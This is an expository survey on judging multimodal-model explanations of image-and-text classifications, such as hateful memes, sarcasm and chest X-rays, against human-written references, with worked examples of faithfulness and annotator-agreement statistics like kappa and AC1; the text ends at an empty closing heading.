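# Evaluating LLM-written explanations of image-and-text classifications against human-written explanations

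## Image-and-text classification with written explanations

Image-and-text classification assigns an item that combines a picture with words to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a meme might be classified as "hateful" or "not hateful", and a chest X-ray with a note about the patient as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A multimodal model, meaning a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text, can classify the item and write an explanation, which is a reason for the class it picked. Multimodal models are now common tools for detecting hateful memes, and according to *Learn Before You Judge* (2026), researchers increasingly use them to explain the result as well.

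Labels are simple to check in principle. The dataset's annotators, or experts, gave each item a gold label, the class treated as correct, and a program can count how often the model's label matches it. Explanations have no such answer key, so researchers usually compare the model's text with a reference explanation that a person wrote for the same item. But a model's explanation can read much like a person's and still misdescribe the picture. It can also describe the picture accurately but have little to do with how the model chose its label. A fluent explanation may also lead a reader to accept a wrong label.

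### What the models classify

*e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark for such explanations, divides the task into two functions. One takes the visual input V and the language input L and returns an answer, M_T(V, L) = a. The other takes the same inputs and returns an explanation of how they lead to that answer, M_E(V, L) = e. The full model returns the pair (a, e). This notation does not require e to reflect the computation that produced a, which accounts for much of the difficulty in judging explanations.

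The label often depends on how the picture and the words combine. In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) give the example of "love the way you smell today". The sentence and a photo of a skunk are each harmless, but together they make an insult. Replacing the skunk with roses removes the insult. Their dataset of 10,000 memes includes many such swaps, called "benign confounders", which are minimal changes to the image or the text that flip the label from hateful to not hateful. The label also depends on a written definition, which covers attacks on people for characteristics such as ethnicity, religion or disability but exempts attacks on groups that perpetrate hate. An annotator therefore sometimes has to know who the people in the picture are.

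Figurative memes require a similar combination. In *I Came, I Saw, I Explained*, Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) ask models to detect six types of figurative meaning, including irony, metaphor and allusion. One meme can contain several types. Their opening example pairs a grumpy cat with "I came, I saw, I complained", a play on Caesar's boast. Sarcasm often relies on an obvious contradiction between text and image. *Nice perfume. How long did you marinate in it?* (2021) discusses a post whose text praises an internet connection and mentions 70 megabits per second, while its image shows 0.21.

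Visual entailment treats a picture as evidence for or against a sentence. The label is "entailment" if the picture makes the sentence true, "contradiction" if it makes it false, and "neutral" if it does neither. In *Understanding Figurative Meaning through Explainable Visual Entailment*, Saakyan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) recast metaphors, sarcasm and jokes in this form. They dropped the neutral label because, they argued, an explanation for it would merely describe the image.

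Medical versions are usually exam questions. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) uses the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge as a test. Each question presents a clinical image and five possible answers, and most include a short case description. This is still classification, but the classes change from question to question.

### Who wants the explanations

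Researchers on hateful memes most often have content moderators in mind as the audience for explanations. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, describe how social media platforms usually moderate posts. Automatic systems search for policy violations and immediately remove posts they flag with high confidence. Trained reviewers judge the rest, along with posts that users report and appeals against earlier decisions. The label "hateful" alone gives these reviewers little information. Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO-HM*, argue that moderators also need to know the type of attack and why the system considers the meme harmful.

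Even a finer label may not be enough. Hee, Chong and Lee (2023), in *Decoding the Underlying Meaning of Multimodal Hateful Memes*, show a meme that joins a remark about the smell of gas to a picture of Anne Frank. A moderator who does not recognise her will miss the reference to the Holocaust, and the category "religion" will not explain it. Hee and colleagues also suggest showing the reason to users who are about to share such a meme, so that they can reconsider. In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users a statement of reasons whenever they remove or restrict content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the statement must include the grounds for the decision and the facts behind it. A model's explanation could serve as a draft of that statement if it describes the post accurately.

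Clinicians have a different stake because they are responsible for the diagnosis. The literature review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* argues that they must be able to interpret a model's prediction and check it against their own clinical knowledge. An explanation gives them grounds to confirm or challenge the prediction. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* presented this use to radiologists who were staging lung cancer with a simulated AI system. Text also suits radiologists because they already write reports. The four radiologists consulted for *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* preferred textual explanations because these fitted that workflow.

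Researchers who don't have time to label data by hand want explanations so that they can check a model's labels. Zhou and colleagues prompt the model to act as an "expert linguistic annotator" and justify each label by pointing to parts of the image or text. Some researchers use models to write explanations for items whose labels they already know. Saakyan and colleagues had GPT-4, a multimodal model from OpenAI, draft many such explanations, then paid experts to check and edit them.

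### How a model produces a label and an explanation

A multimodal model writes its answer in small pieces, and each piece depends on the input and on everything the model has written so far. The order of label and explanation therefore matters. Write x for the image and text, y for the label and z for the explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sets out the two orders as follows, where "~" means that the model draws its output from the probability distribution on the right:

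- Label first: y ~ p(y | x), then z ~ p(z | x, y)
- Explanation first: z ~ p(z | x), then y ~ p(y | x, z)

Both arrangements are older than multimodal chatbots. *e-SNLI* (2018) tried them on pairs of sentences, without images. Sun lists joint generation as another arrangement, in which one system produces the label and the explanation, but a model that writes from left to right still has to produce one before the other.

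When the model gives the label first, its explanation is a justification after the fact. The prompt from Zhou and colleagues requires this order, in a structured record with a field for the label followed by a field for the explanation. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) separates the steps further. The model gives only its answer, then receives that answer back with the request "Please explain the reasoning behind your answer". The paper presents this separation as a way to ensure that the explanation reflects the model's own line of thought, but the separation guarantees only that the explanation had no part in producing the answer. The explanation may still misdescribe how the model reached that answer.

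Explanation-first prompts often prescribe the steps. To detect sarcastic captions, *PragMatch* (2026) has the model describe the image, describe the text, explain what the two mean together, state the author's intended message, and only then answer yes or no. For medical images, *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (2024) asks for a description of the image, then relevant medical knowledge, then reasoning and an answer. Mei and colleagues call the same order "explain-then-detect" when they apply it to memes. The explanation can influence the label but doesn't have to. In the formula, y depends on x as well as on z, so the model still has the original image and text and may choose a label without using its explanation. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*,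 use the order as a test by keeping the instructions the same, swapping the order, and checking whether the answer changes.

Sometimes a separate model writes the explanation, since many classifiers in everyday use output only a probability for each class. Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, leave such a classifier unchanged and feed its internal representation of a meme to a small language model, which they train on human-written explanations. The language model could learn what people tend to say about such memes regardless of what the classifier computed, so they add training objectives meant to keep the explanations consistent with the classifier's computation. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) instead has a language model describe the output of an attribution method, which calculates how much each input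 contributed to the prediction. Hee and Lee (2025), in *Demystifying Hateful Content*, reverse the order by having a multimodal model write an interpretation of the meme, which a separate classifier then reads together with the meme itself.

In a simpler setup, the model does no classification. To build its dataset, *Explainable Multimodal Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Dependency-guided Large Language Model* (2026) gives a model the image, the text and the correct sentiment, and asks why that sentiment is correct. The response may explain the post well, but it cannot explain how the model reached the label, because the model was given the label.

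### One post, four outputs

The following example is invented but similar to real posts. For instance, *CofiPara* (2024) reproduces a tweet about the first day of summer camp that pairs the words "oh joy" with a map of heavy rain.

A photo of a flooded street with no traffic has the caption "Perfect weather for a drive". The gold label is "sarcastic", and the reference explanation is "The street is under water, so the weather is terrible for driving and the caption means the opposite." Four models produce outputs A to D. For A and D, a tester also pairs the same caption with a photo of a dry, sunny road, which makes the caption sincere.

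| Output | Label | Explanation | Label with the sunny road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sarcastic | "The caption praises the weather, but the street is under water, so driving there would be miserable." | Not sarcastic |
| B | Sarcastic | "The caption praises the weather, but a traffic jam fills the street, so driving there would be miserable." | Not tried |
| C | Not sarcastic | "The writer enjoys rain. A wet, quiet street makes for a peaceful drive, and the caption shares that pleasure." | Not tried |
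| D | Sarcastic | The same words as A | Sarcastic |

Closeness to a reference is how closely an explanation resembles the human-written one, in wording or in meaning. A scores well on it, and so does B, at least by a count of shared words, because B differs from A in only one clause. That clause is false, however, so B fails on correctness, which is whether an explanation's statements about the image, the text and the background facts are true. B fails even though its label is right. *e-ViL* describes the same kind of failure, in which an explanation mentions a person on a surfboard and the answer "surfing" is right, but the surfer in the picture is a dog. Conversely, "Nobody would take a car through that" is correct and explains the flooded-street post well, but it shares hardly any words with the reference.

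C has the wrong label, but a reader could not tell this from its wording alone. Plausibility is how convincing human readers find an explanation. A reader who has only the caption and C's explanation might find C convincing, since some people do like driving in the rain, but most readers who also saw the photo would not. C is also consistent, because its explanation supports its label and does not contradict itself. An inconsistent output would give the label "not sarcastic" and then say that the flood shows the writer means the opposite. C makes the mistake of assuming that positive wording must be sincere even when the image contradicts it, which *ProCrit* (2026) lists among the typical misunderstandings in its scoring guide for sarcasm reasoning.

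A and D give the same words and the same label for the same post, so they are equally close to the reference, equally correct and equally consistent. They differ only in what happens when the tester changes the picture. Suppose the model behind D has learned that captions beginning "Perfect weather" are usually jokes, and ignores the road. Its explanation is then true of the post but lacks faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects what actually led the model to its label. A's label changed, which is encouraging, but the model may have reacted to the grey sky rather than the water below it. Zhou and colleagues instead use "faithfulness" to mean whether the meme supports every part of the explanation, which is a matter of correctness.

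A faithful explanation can be wrong about the post. If the model behind C took the cheerful wording literally, C accurately describes how it made a bad decision. B could be faithful too, if the model somehow registered a traffic jam and based its label on that.

An explanation is useful to the extent that it helps a reader do a task better, so its usefulness depends on the task. For a moderator deciding about this one post, A and D are equally useful because both direct attention to the water, though neither adds much if the moderator has already noticed it. B may do harm, because the moderator may look for a traffic jam, find none, and overrule a correct label. C does harm if it persuades the moderator to accept its wrong label, a mistake called over-reliance, but it may help if the moderator becomes suspicious because it doesn't mention the flood. D misleads an engineer who wants to know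 how the model will handle next week's posts. It suggests that the model takes the state of the road into account, but the model will keep labelling sincere captions under sunny photos as sarcastic.

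## Human-written explanations as the reference

The person who writes a reference explanation usually knows the label already and needs instructions on what to mention and how much to write. These instructions vary a lot between datasets, and they determine what a model has to do to match the reference.

### Reasons for hateful memes

Hee and colleagues built HatReD, short for "Hateful meme with Reasons Dataset", on a Facebook collection in which annotators had already marked whom each hateful meme attacks and how. They recruited four native English speakers and showed them each meme, the characteristic under attack (such as nationality), the type of attack (such as contempt) and a list of "web entities", which are names that a Google service associates with an image. For the Anne Frank meme described earlier, the list included her name, but also "Berlin", "Madame Tussauds" and "wax sculpture".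 The new annotators could look up unfamiliar names and slurs on Wikipedia or in Hatebase, an online database of hate speech terms.

The annotators already knew that each meme was hateful and only had to write the reason. Each reason had to follow one of two templates, which start with either a verb or the phrase "use of derogatory terms against" and continue with the target and the hateful implication. The reason for the Anne Frank meme follows the verb template: "Disrespects the jews by downplaying the burning of jews during the holocaust".

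In each of four practice rounds, every annotator wrote reasons for 20 memes, and the others rated those reasons from 1 to 5 for fluency and for relevance, meaning how accurately they reflected the implied hate. The group then discussed how to improve the poorly rated reasons. The finished dataset has 3,304 reasons for 3,228 memes, with extra reasons for some memes that attack more than one group. Nearly every meme has a single reference, and the references average under 14 words.

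As a final check, the annotators rated each other's reasons for 1,200 memes, with averages of 4.97 for fluency and 4.81 for relevance. These scores are very high, but the raters were the same four people who had trained together, and the templates supplied much of the grammar. Outside raters might have been stricter. The reason for the Anne Frank meme, for example, is accurate but doesn't mention her or anything else in the picture. Kmainasi, Hasnat and colleagues (2025) decided against using HatReD in *MemeIntel* on similar grounds, citing a "lack of naturalness" and arguing that its explanations do not fully account for the image.

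### Explanations that people wrote for a different input

The visual entailment dataset e-SNLI-VE is much larger, with over 430,000 items, because it reuses existing explanations. Crowd workers wrote them for e-SNLI, the text-only version of the task, which uses a sentence called the premise instead of a picture. Each premise was originally a photo caption, so researchers could replace it with the photo. *e-ViL* then attached the old explanations to the new image-and-text pairs.

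A photo usually shows more than its caption mentions, so a label that fits the caption can be wrong for the photo. One caption reads "A man and woman getting married", which leaves open whether they are inside a church, so the original label was "neutral". Other captions for the same photo mention sunlight and an open-air wedding, so "neutral" is wrong for the photo. In a sample of 535 pairs, the team found errors in 38.6% of the neutral labels. After the simple merge, 36% of the explanations were incorrect, 22% were correct but had an obvious better alternative, and 42% were both correct and relevant.

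The team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the neutral pairs in the validation and test sets and write new explanations. The workers had to highlight words in the sentence and use at least half of them in the explanation. They changed 39% of the neutral labels.

The team relied on automatic filters for the rest:

- A keyword filter removed explanations with words such as "synonym" or "rephrasing", which referred to the wording of a caption that was no longer there.
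- A similarity filter removed items where the caption and the sentence were almost identical, because workers had often just repeated both.
- An uncertainty filter removed items where a text model's judgments varied widely across the photo's five captions.
- For the training set, another filter removed neutral pairs if the photo's captions strongly suggested a different label. In the sample, this lowered the error rate among neutral labels from 39% to 24%.

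The *e-ViL* team then had outside annotators judge whether the human explanations justified the answers in e-SNLI-VE, in VCR, which has questions about film images, and in VQA-X, which has questions about photos. The annotators answered "yes" or "weak yes" for 82.8% of explanations in e-SNLI-VE, 87.9% in VCR and 91.4% in VQA-X. The figures fall to 55.1%, 51.3% and 66.3% if only "yes" answers count. Even if a model reproduced these explanations word for word, raters would still have reservations about a third to a half of them.

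Writing new explanations did not solve the problem. The team found flaws in 17% of 100 new explanations for neutral pairs, about the same share as in the dataset overall. The task itself is part of the difficulty, because an explanation can't satisfy everyone if people disagree about the label it supports. When three of the researchers labelled 100 pairs, all three agreed on only 54. A good rating also doesn't mean that an explanation depends on the picture. VQA-X has the highest ratings of the three datasets, but *e-ViL* criticises many of its explanations as trivial. For example, anyone could explain the answer "surfing" with "because she is riding a wave on a surfboard" without seeing the photo.

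### Sentences from radiology reports

Radiologists routinely explain their findings in their reports, so expert explanations already exist without anyone having to write them for a dataset. *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language* (Kayser, Emde and colleagues, 2022) extracts such explanations from a public collection of 227,827 chest X-ray reports to create the MIMIC-NLE dataset.

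The team looked for phrases such as "compatible with" and "worrisome for", which usually connect an observation to a possible disease. A program called CheXbert then identified which of 14 findings each sentence mentioned and whether the radiologist was certain about them, but not which finding explained which. If a sentence mentions both consolidation (an area where fluid or other material has replaced the air in the lung) and pneumonia, the consolidation is almost always evidence for the pneumonia. The relationship between consolidation and atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung) is less clear, because the consolidation may be evidence for the atelectasis, or a different finding may explain both. With help from a radiologist, the team listed the combinations where the relationship was clear and turned them into 12 rules, which produced 38,003 explanations.

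One of the researchers checked 100 of these and found that in 92 the sentence used the extracted evidence to explain the extracted diagnosis. This doesn't show that the radiologist was right about the patient.

In a separate test, a clinician reviewed 50 scans, each with a diagnosis and four explanations in random order, and rated each explanation from 1 to 5. One explanation came from the radiologist's report and three from models. The radiologists' explanations averaged only 3.20, and the best model's averaged 2.90. Depending on the model, the clinician rated 40% to 48% of the generated explanations at least as highly as the radiologist's. The models were small and far behind current ones, so their scores were close to the radiologists' mostly because the radiologists' scores were low.

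Kayser and colleagues attribute the low rating mainly to the clinician disagreeing with the report's author, sometimes because the author had information about the patient that the clinician lacked. Some references also described a change since an earlier scan, which a single image cannot show. An expert reference can therefore be right and still be an unfair standard for a model that receives only the scan.

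The references are also repetitive. *WeNLEX* (2026) identifies only one dataset of written explanations for chest X-ray classification and reports that about 77% of the explanations in it cite lung opacity, a hazy or white area on the scan. A model can therefore often name the same evidence as the radiologist by mentioning lung opacity every time.

### Drafts from a language model

Many recent "gold" explanations started as the output of a language model. Kmainasi, Hasnat and colleagues used GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, to explain the memes in the English Hateful Memes dataset and in ArMeme, a set of Arabic memes labeled for propaganda. They gave GPT-4o each meme with its gold label and asked for an explanation of up to 100 words. For each Arabic meme, they collected one explanation in Arabic and one in English.

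Six annotators, all native Arabic speakers fluent in English, then rated explanations from the test sets. Each explanation received three ratings from 1 to 5 for informativeness, clarity, plausibility and "faithfulness", which here meant whether the text gave the factors that justify the label. Average scores for the hateful memes ranged from 4.01 to 4.18. The Arabic explanations scored at least 4.64 on every scale, but the English explanations of the same Arabic memes scored 3.81 for plausibility and 3.91 for faithfulness. The researchers concluded that explanations from stronger models can serve as a gold standard for training smaller ones. The ratings suggest that people found most of the explanations acceptable, but the annotators did not rate human-written explanations of the same memes, so we can't tell from the scores whether GPT-4o's were better or worse.

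Using GPT-4o's explanations as references becomes circular when a model is also trained to match them. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) rewarded the model during training for writing explanations similar to GPT-4o's, then used GPT-4o's explanations again to evaluate it. A model can raise its score by writing more like GPT-4o. If GPT-4o and the raters both missed a cultural reference, a model's explanation could score lower for including it. For the Arabic memes, the team used the English explanations, which had the lower ratings, because earlier research had found that language models are often more reliable when prompted in English.

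Bandyopadhyay and colleagues went further and had people edit the drafts. They also started with GPT-4o and the Hateful Memes dataset, but their prompt combined the meme's text with web entities and a caption from another model, so a mistake in the caption could end up in the explanation. Three master's students rated explanations for 200 memes and judged 49% highly relevant, 33% partially relevant and 18% not relevant.

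The same three students then went through the explanations for the 596 offensive memes in the test set and edited 297 of them. They cut long explanations to one sentence, removed redundant information and rewrote explanations that gave the wrong reason. The researchers measured the similarity between the old and new versions and concluded that even the most heavily edited quarter had needed only minor changes. That conclusion is too generous, because changing a few words can greatly alter the meaning. Replacing "Muslims" with "Jews", for example, changes the group that the explanation identifies as the meme's target. The share of test explanations that needed an edit, which was half, is a better indication of the drafts' quality.

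*Towards reliable multimodal disaster severity assessment through preference optimization* (Zhang, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate process for building CrisisMMD-R, a dataset of explanations of why a social media post about a natural disaster, with its photo, shows severe damage, mild damage, or little or none. Qwen-VL-Max, a multimodal model from Alibaba, drafted explanations for 3,526 posts. Trained contributors scored drafts from 1 to 5 on their use of the evidence, their reasoning and how natural the text sounded. A draft passed if it scored at least 12 in total and at least 3 on each scale, and one of two expert reviewers then checked it. Of the 1,571 drafts reported at this stage, 1,284 passed both checks, and the reviewers rewrote the other 287.

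The scoring guide rewards style as well as substance. The top score for naturalness goes to text that "reads like a human expert analysis" and states the damage level. A draft that overlooks some important evidence can still pass with scores of 3 for evidence, 4 for reasoning and 5 for naturalness.

Only one contributor scored each draft, so the team could not calculate how well contributors agreed. Instead, they compared the two reviewers' decisions. Each reviewer accepted 642 drafts, and one revised 144 while the other revised 143. Using a statistical test, they found no sign that the outcome depended on the reviewer. But the reviewers looked at different drafts, so their similar acceptance rates don't show that they would agree on which drafts are good.

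The main model that Zhang and colleagues trained on these explanations also belongs to the Qwen family. It may imitate Qwen-VL-Max's style more easily than another company's model would, which would give it an advantage in any comparison with the references. The team did repeat the training with InternVL3 and LLaVA, from other model families, to test whether the method worked more widely.

The roles can also be reversed, with a model editing human drafts. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal UNcommonsense*, asked 26 graduate students to explain how a picture could fit with an unexpected outcome, such as a photo of blackened bananas and a person who enjoys banana bread. GPT-4o then rewrote the explanations to make them clearer and more specific. It also scored explanations for specificity from 1 to 5. The students' own averaged 2.29, those a model wrote alone 3.46, and the rewritten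 ones 3.63. Son and colleagues chose the rewritten versions as their reference partly because of these scores. The students' explanations may well have been vague, but GPT-4o may also have favored the rewritten versions because it had edited them itself.

### Is a human explanation ground truth?

When annotators agree on a gold label, it can reasonably be treated as the only right answer, but there is usually more than one correct way to explain it. *e-ViL* gives the example of the question "Is the girl happy?" with the answer "Yes". One explanation could mention her big smile and another the goal her team has just scored. Both could be correct despite having almost nothing in common. If the reference mentions the smile, a model's explanation that mentions the goal will look wrong.

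Instructions narrow the range of answers, which makes references more consistent but also more arbitrary. HatReD's templates produce a statement about a target, so a longer explanation of the image and the text will differ from the reference even if both are right. Tan (2021) shows in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* that small differences in the wording of instructions matter too. For film reviews, one group of researchers asked annotators to highlight the most important words that would tell someone to see the film, while another asked for all words that reflected the sentiment. Both sets of highlights count as human explanations of the same kind of label, even though the annotators were asked for different things.

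Highlights have a practical advantage over sentences because annotators can vote on them. In *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media*, Nguyen, Rudra and Nejdl (2026) had three annotators mark the words in disaster tweets that explained the label, and settled disagreements by majority. Three differently worded sentences have no obvious majority. But highlights leave out the reasoning, and Tan argues that evidence alone does not explain a label because it doesn't show how the evidence leads to that label. Marking images is harder than marking text. Nguyen and colleagues considered it "costly and ill-defined" to have people mark image regions, so they derived the regions automatically from the highlighted words.

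Crowd workers also tend to write very little. Tan quotes an example from e-SNLI in which the premise describes men in green hats who appear to be attending a gay pride festival, and the other sentence is "Men are attending a festival." The worker's explanation was "The men are attending the festival." In another example, the sentence to explain was that bikers are on a stone road, and the worker wrote that the spectators imply a bike competition. Neither explanation would help anyone judge a model's reasoning, because the first repeats the conclusion and the second supports a different one.

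Tan's deeper objection is that people may be unable to explain their correct judgments. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why it does. People can also be wrong about their own reasons. Tan cites the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people's reports of their mental processes can be highly inaccurate. Tan also cites later research on admissions decisions, in which people used legitimate criteria to justify preferences that were really about race. Even a sound explanation leaves out steps, because people don't explain from first principles why a photo shows a festival.

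This objection is strongest if the reference is supposed to record how a person reached the label, but many references are not such records. The HatReD annotators received the label and the type of attack before they wrote anything, so their reasons are arguments for a conclusion that someone else had reached. Readers can judge those arguments without knowing what the annotators were thinking. For example, they can check the claim "This meme mocks the victims of the Holocaust" against the meme itself. The objection does rule out treating the reference as evidence of how people think. It also gives researchers a reason to check references before relying on them, as does Tan's point that people also write explanations for incorrect labels.

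### When readers prefer the model's explanation

If human explanations were a reliable upper limit, readers should prefer them to a model's. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with GPT-3, a text-only OpenAI language model from 2020, on three datasets of crowd-written explanations. CoS-E and ECQA explain answers to commonsense questions, and e-SNLI is the source of the explanations in e-SNLI-VE. For 250 items from each dataset, three readers each saw the item, its gold label and two explanations, and chose the one they preferred.

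GPT-3 learned the task from a few examples in its prompt. In one version of the experiment, these examples were crowd-written explanations from the dataset. In the other, the researchers wrote the examples themselves.

| Dataset | Who wrote the examples | Preferred GPT-3 | Preferred crowd workers | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | Crowd workers | 44.8% | 20.3% | 34.9% |
| CoS-E | Researchers | 78.9% | 7.2% | 13.9% |
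| ECQA | Crowd workers | 34.4% | 52.7% | 12.9% |
| ECQA | Researchers | 45.7% | 44.5% | 9.7% |
| e-SNLI | Crowd workers | 24.8% | 63.6% | 11.6% |
| e-SNLI | Researchers | 40.7% | 49.6% | 9.7% |

Readers clearly preferred GPT-3's explanations only on CoS-E, which contains many ungrammatical human explanations. One reads, in full, "being employed applying for job". On ECQA and e-SNLI, readers preferred the crowd workers' explanations when GPT-3's prompt contained crowd-written examples. When the prompt contained better examples, readers liked the two about equally on ECQA and preferred the crowd workers' explanations by a smaller margin on e-SNLI. The results therefore depend heavily on how carefully the human explanations were written, including those in the prompt.

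In a second study, Wiegreffe and colleagues had people rate individual qualities of the explanations. GPT-3's explanations were more grammatical than the crowd's, but they contained less new information than those in ECQA and e-SNLI and supported the label less well. Readers' ratings of overall acceptability correlated modestly with grammar (0.31) and hardly at all with new information (0.05). A preference for the model's text may therefore partly reflect a preference for clean prose. Current models write much better than GPT-3 did, so they would probably do better in the same comparison, but that wouldn't show that their explanations contain more of what a reader needs to know.

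*Concept Induction using LLMs* (2024) found the opposite for images. When people chose the explanation that best described the difference between two categories of images, they consistently preferred human-written explanations to GPT-4's. GPT-4's explanations fell short mostly because they introduced concepts unrelated to the images, though people did prefer them for some sets of images.

Some researchers have responded by no longer treating human explanations as the reference. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) collected explanations from language models and from seven people, three of whom had professional experience in language assessment. Two human evaluators and GPT-4o then judged all of the explanations as good or bad by the same criteria. A person's explanation can therefore be judged worse than a model's, but the evaluators have to recognise a good explanation without a reference.

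### What an expert reference can still catch

An explanation is hard to judge when it depends on knowledge the evaluator doesn't have. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues give an example of a meme that mocks Jews and uses the word "goyim", a Hebrew and Yiddish term for non-Jews. Their system correctly labelled the meme offensive, but explained that it promotes negative stereotypes about Muslims. The explanation is fluent and supports the label, so a moderator who doesn't know the word could easily accept it. The reference explanation is that the meme promotes antisemitism, so anyone who compares the two can see that the system named the wrong group.

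That reference is one short sentence from a set that GPT-4o drafted and students corrected. To expose the mistake, it only needs to contain a relevant fact that the model got wrong. It doesn't have to be the only good explanation of the meme or describe anyone's thought process. Radiology references can work the same way. Kayser and colleagues note that an explanation can be clinically wrong because of where it locates a finding, even though the location takes up only a word or two. A reader who isn't a radiologist probably wouldn't notice from the scan that the model had put an opacity in the wrong part of the lung, but could see that the report put it somewhere else.

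This only works for facts that the writer included. HatReD's reason for the Anne Frank meme mentions the Holocaust but not Anne Frank, even though the annotators could see her name. If a model mistook her for another Holocaust victim but otherwise explained the meme correctly, comparing its explanation with that reference would not reveal the error.

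## Agreement between annotators

Annotator agreement is how far people who work independently give the same labels or ratings. Researchers report it as evidence that human judgments are reliable. In work on explanations it can mean four different things, as the earlier post with a flooded street and the caption "Perfect weather for a drive" shows:

- Agreement on the label: two annotators both call the post sarcastic.
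- Agreement on a rating: two annotators read the same explanation of the post and both give it 4 out of 5.
- Agreement on the reason: two annotators both call the post sarcastic because the street is under water. If one of them instead thinks that captions like this are usually jokes, they share the label but not the reason.
- Agreement between a language model and people: a model that rates the explanation also gives it a 4.

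Papers often report a single number as "agreement", so readers need to check which kind of agreement it measures and how the researchers calculated it.

### How the coefficients work

Percentage agreement, or P_o, is the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. It is easy to understand but can be misleading, because two people who accept nearly everything will usually agree even if they never read the explanations. Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes as one of the most common measures, corrects for this by subtracting P_e, the agreement expected by chance:

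kappa = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_e is the sum, over all categories, of the share of items one annotator put in the category multiplied by the share the other annotator put in it. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators, and a variant called Fleiss' kappa is for more.

Plain kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement, just like a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when ratings are close. *PrivDev* (2026) sets out quadratic weights, where the credit is 1 minus the square of the distance between the two ratings, measured as a fraction of the largest possible distance. On a five-point scale, ratings one point apart get about 0.94 credit, two points 0.75, three points 0.44 and four points 0. The same weights apply to the agreement expected by chance.

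Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if all ratings were pooled and paired at random. Alpha works with any number of annotators, with ordered scales, and with missing ratings. For two annotators and simple categories, it is very close to kappa.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, which *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) gives as follows:

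AC1 = (P_o − P_e*) / (1 − P_e*), where P_e* = [1 / (k − 1)] × Σ p_j (1 − p_j)

Here k is the number of categories and p_j is the share of all ratings in category j. With two categories, P_e* is 2p(1 − p). AC2 is the weighted version for ordered scales.

The chance terms in kappa and AC1 are both 0.5 if two raters each split their answers evenly between "accept" and "reject". As "accept" becomes more common, kappa's chance term rises towards 1 and AC1's falls towards 0.

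### Two cases with 92% agreement

Suppose two raters each accept or reject 100 explanations. In both cases below they agree on 92 of them.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 90 | 46 |
| Both reject | 2 | 46 |
| Only the first rater accepts | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second rater accepts | 4 | 4 |
| Percentage agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.29 | 0.84 |
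| AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

In case 1, each rater accepts 94 explanations and rejects 6. Kappa's chance term is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. AC1's chance term is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113), or about 0.91. In case 2, each rater accepts half of the explanations, both chance terms are 0.5, and both coefficients are 0.84.

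Statisticians call the combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the "kappa paradox". It is especially likely in studies of explanations. Current models write fluently and usually get the main point right, so raters put most explanations at or near the top of the scale. Raters are then very likely to agree by chance.

Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near-matches, can still be low when annotators usually agree. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal summaries, two annotators gave the same rating for the form of a summary 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet weighted kappa was −0.11. If raters use only two neighbouring points on a scale, weighted kappa is identical to plain kappa, because chance agreement gets the same partial credit. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was exactly 0 for sets of items where one annotator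 always chose the most common answer, because observed agreement (P_o) then equals the agreement expected by chance (P_e), however often the annotators agree.

Many researchers switch to AC1 for this reason. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating events in video, reports 91% raw agreement and an AC1 of 0.879 for its quality checks, and justifies using AC1 on the grounds that annotators found most items acceptable. But AC1 has the opposite weakness. Suppose the second rater in case 1 stops reading and accepts all 100 explanations, while the first still rejects 6. The second rater now contributes nothing, yet raw agreement rises to 0.94 and AC1 to about the same, while kappa falls to 0. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites the statisticians Vach and Gerke, who warn that AC1 can't simply be substituted for kappa because it assumes a different model of chance.

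Whether kappa or AC1 is more informative depends on what the ratings are for. If researchers only want to know what share of explanations people find acceptable, case 1 is reassuring, since both raters arrive at 94%. It is not reassuring if they want to find the bad explanations, because each rater rejected six and only two of those were the same. In case 2, each rater rejected 50, and 46 were the same. Kappa reflects this difference better than AC1 does, although the simplest solution is to print the four counts.

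### What reported figures can support

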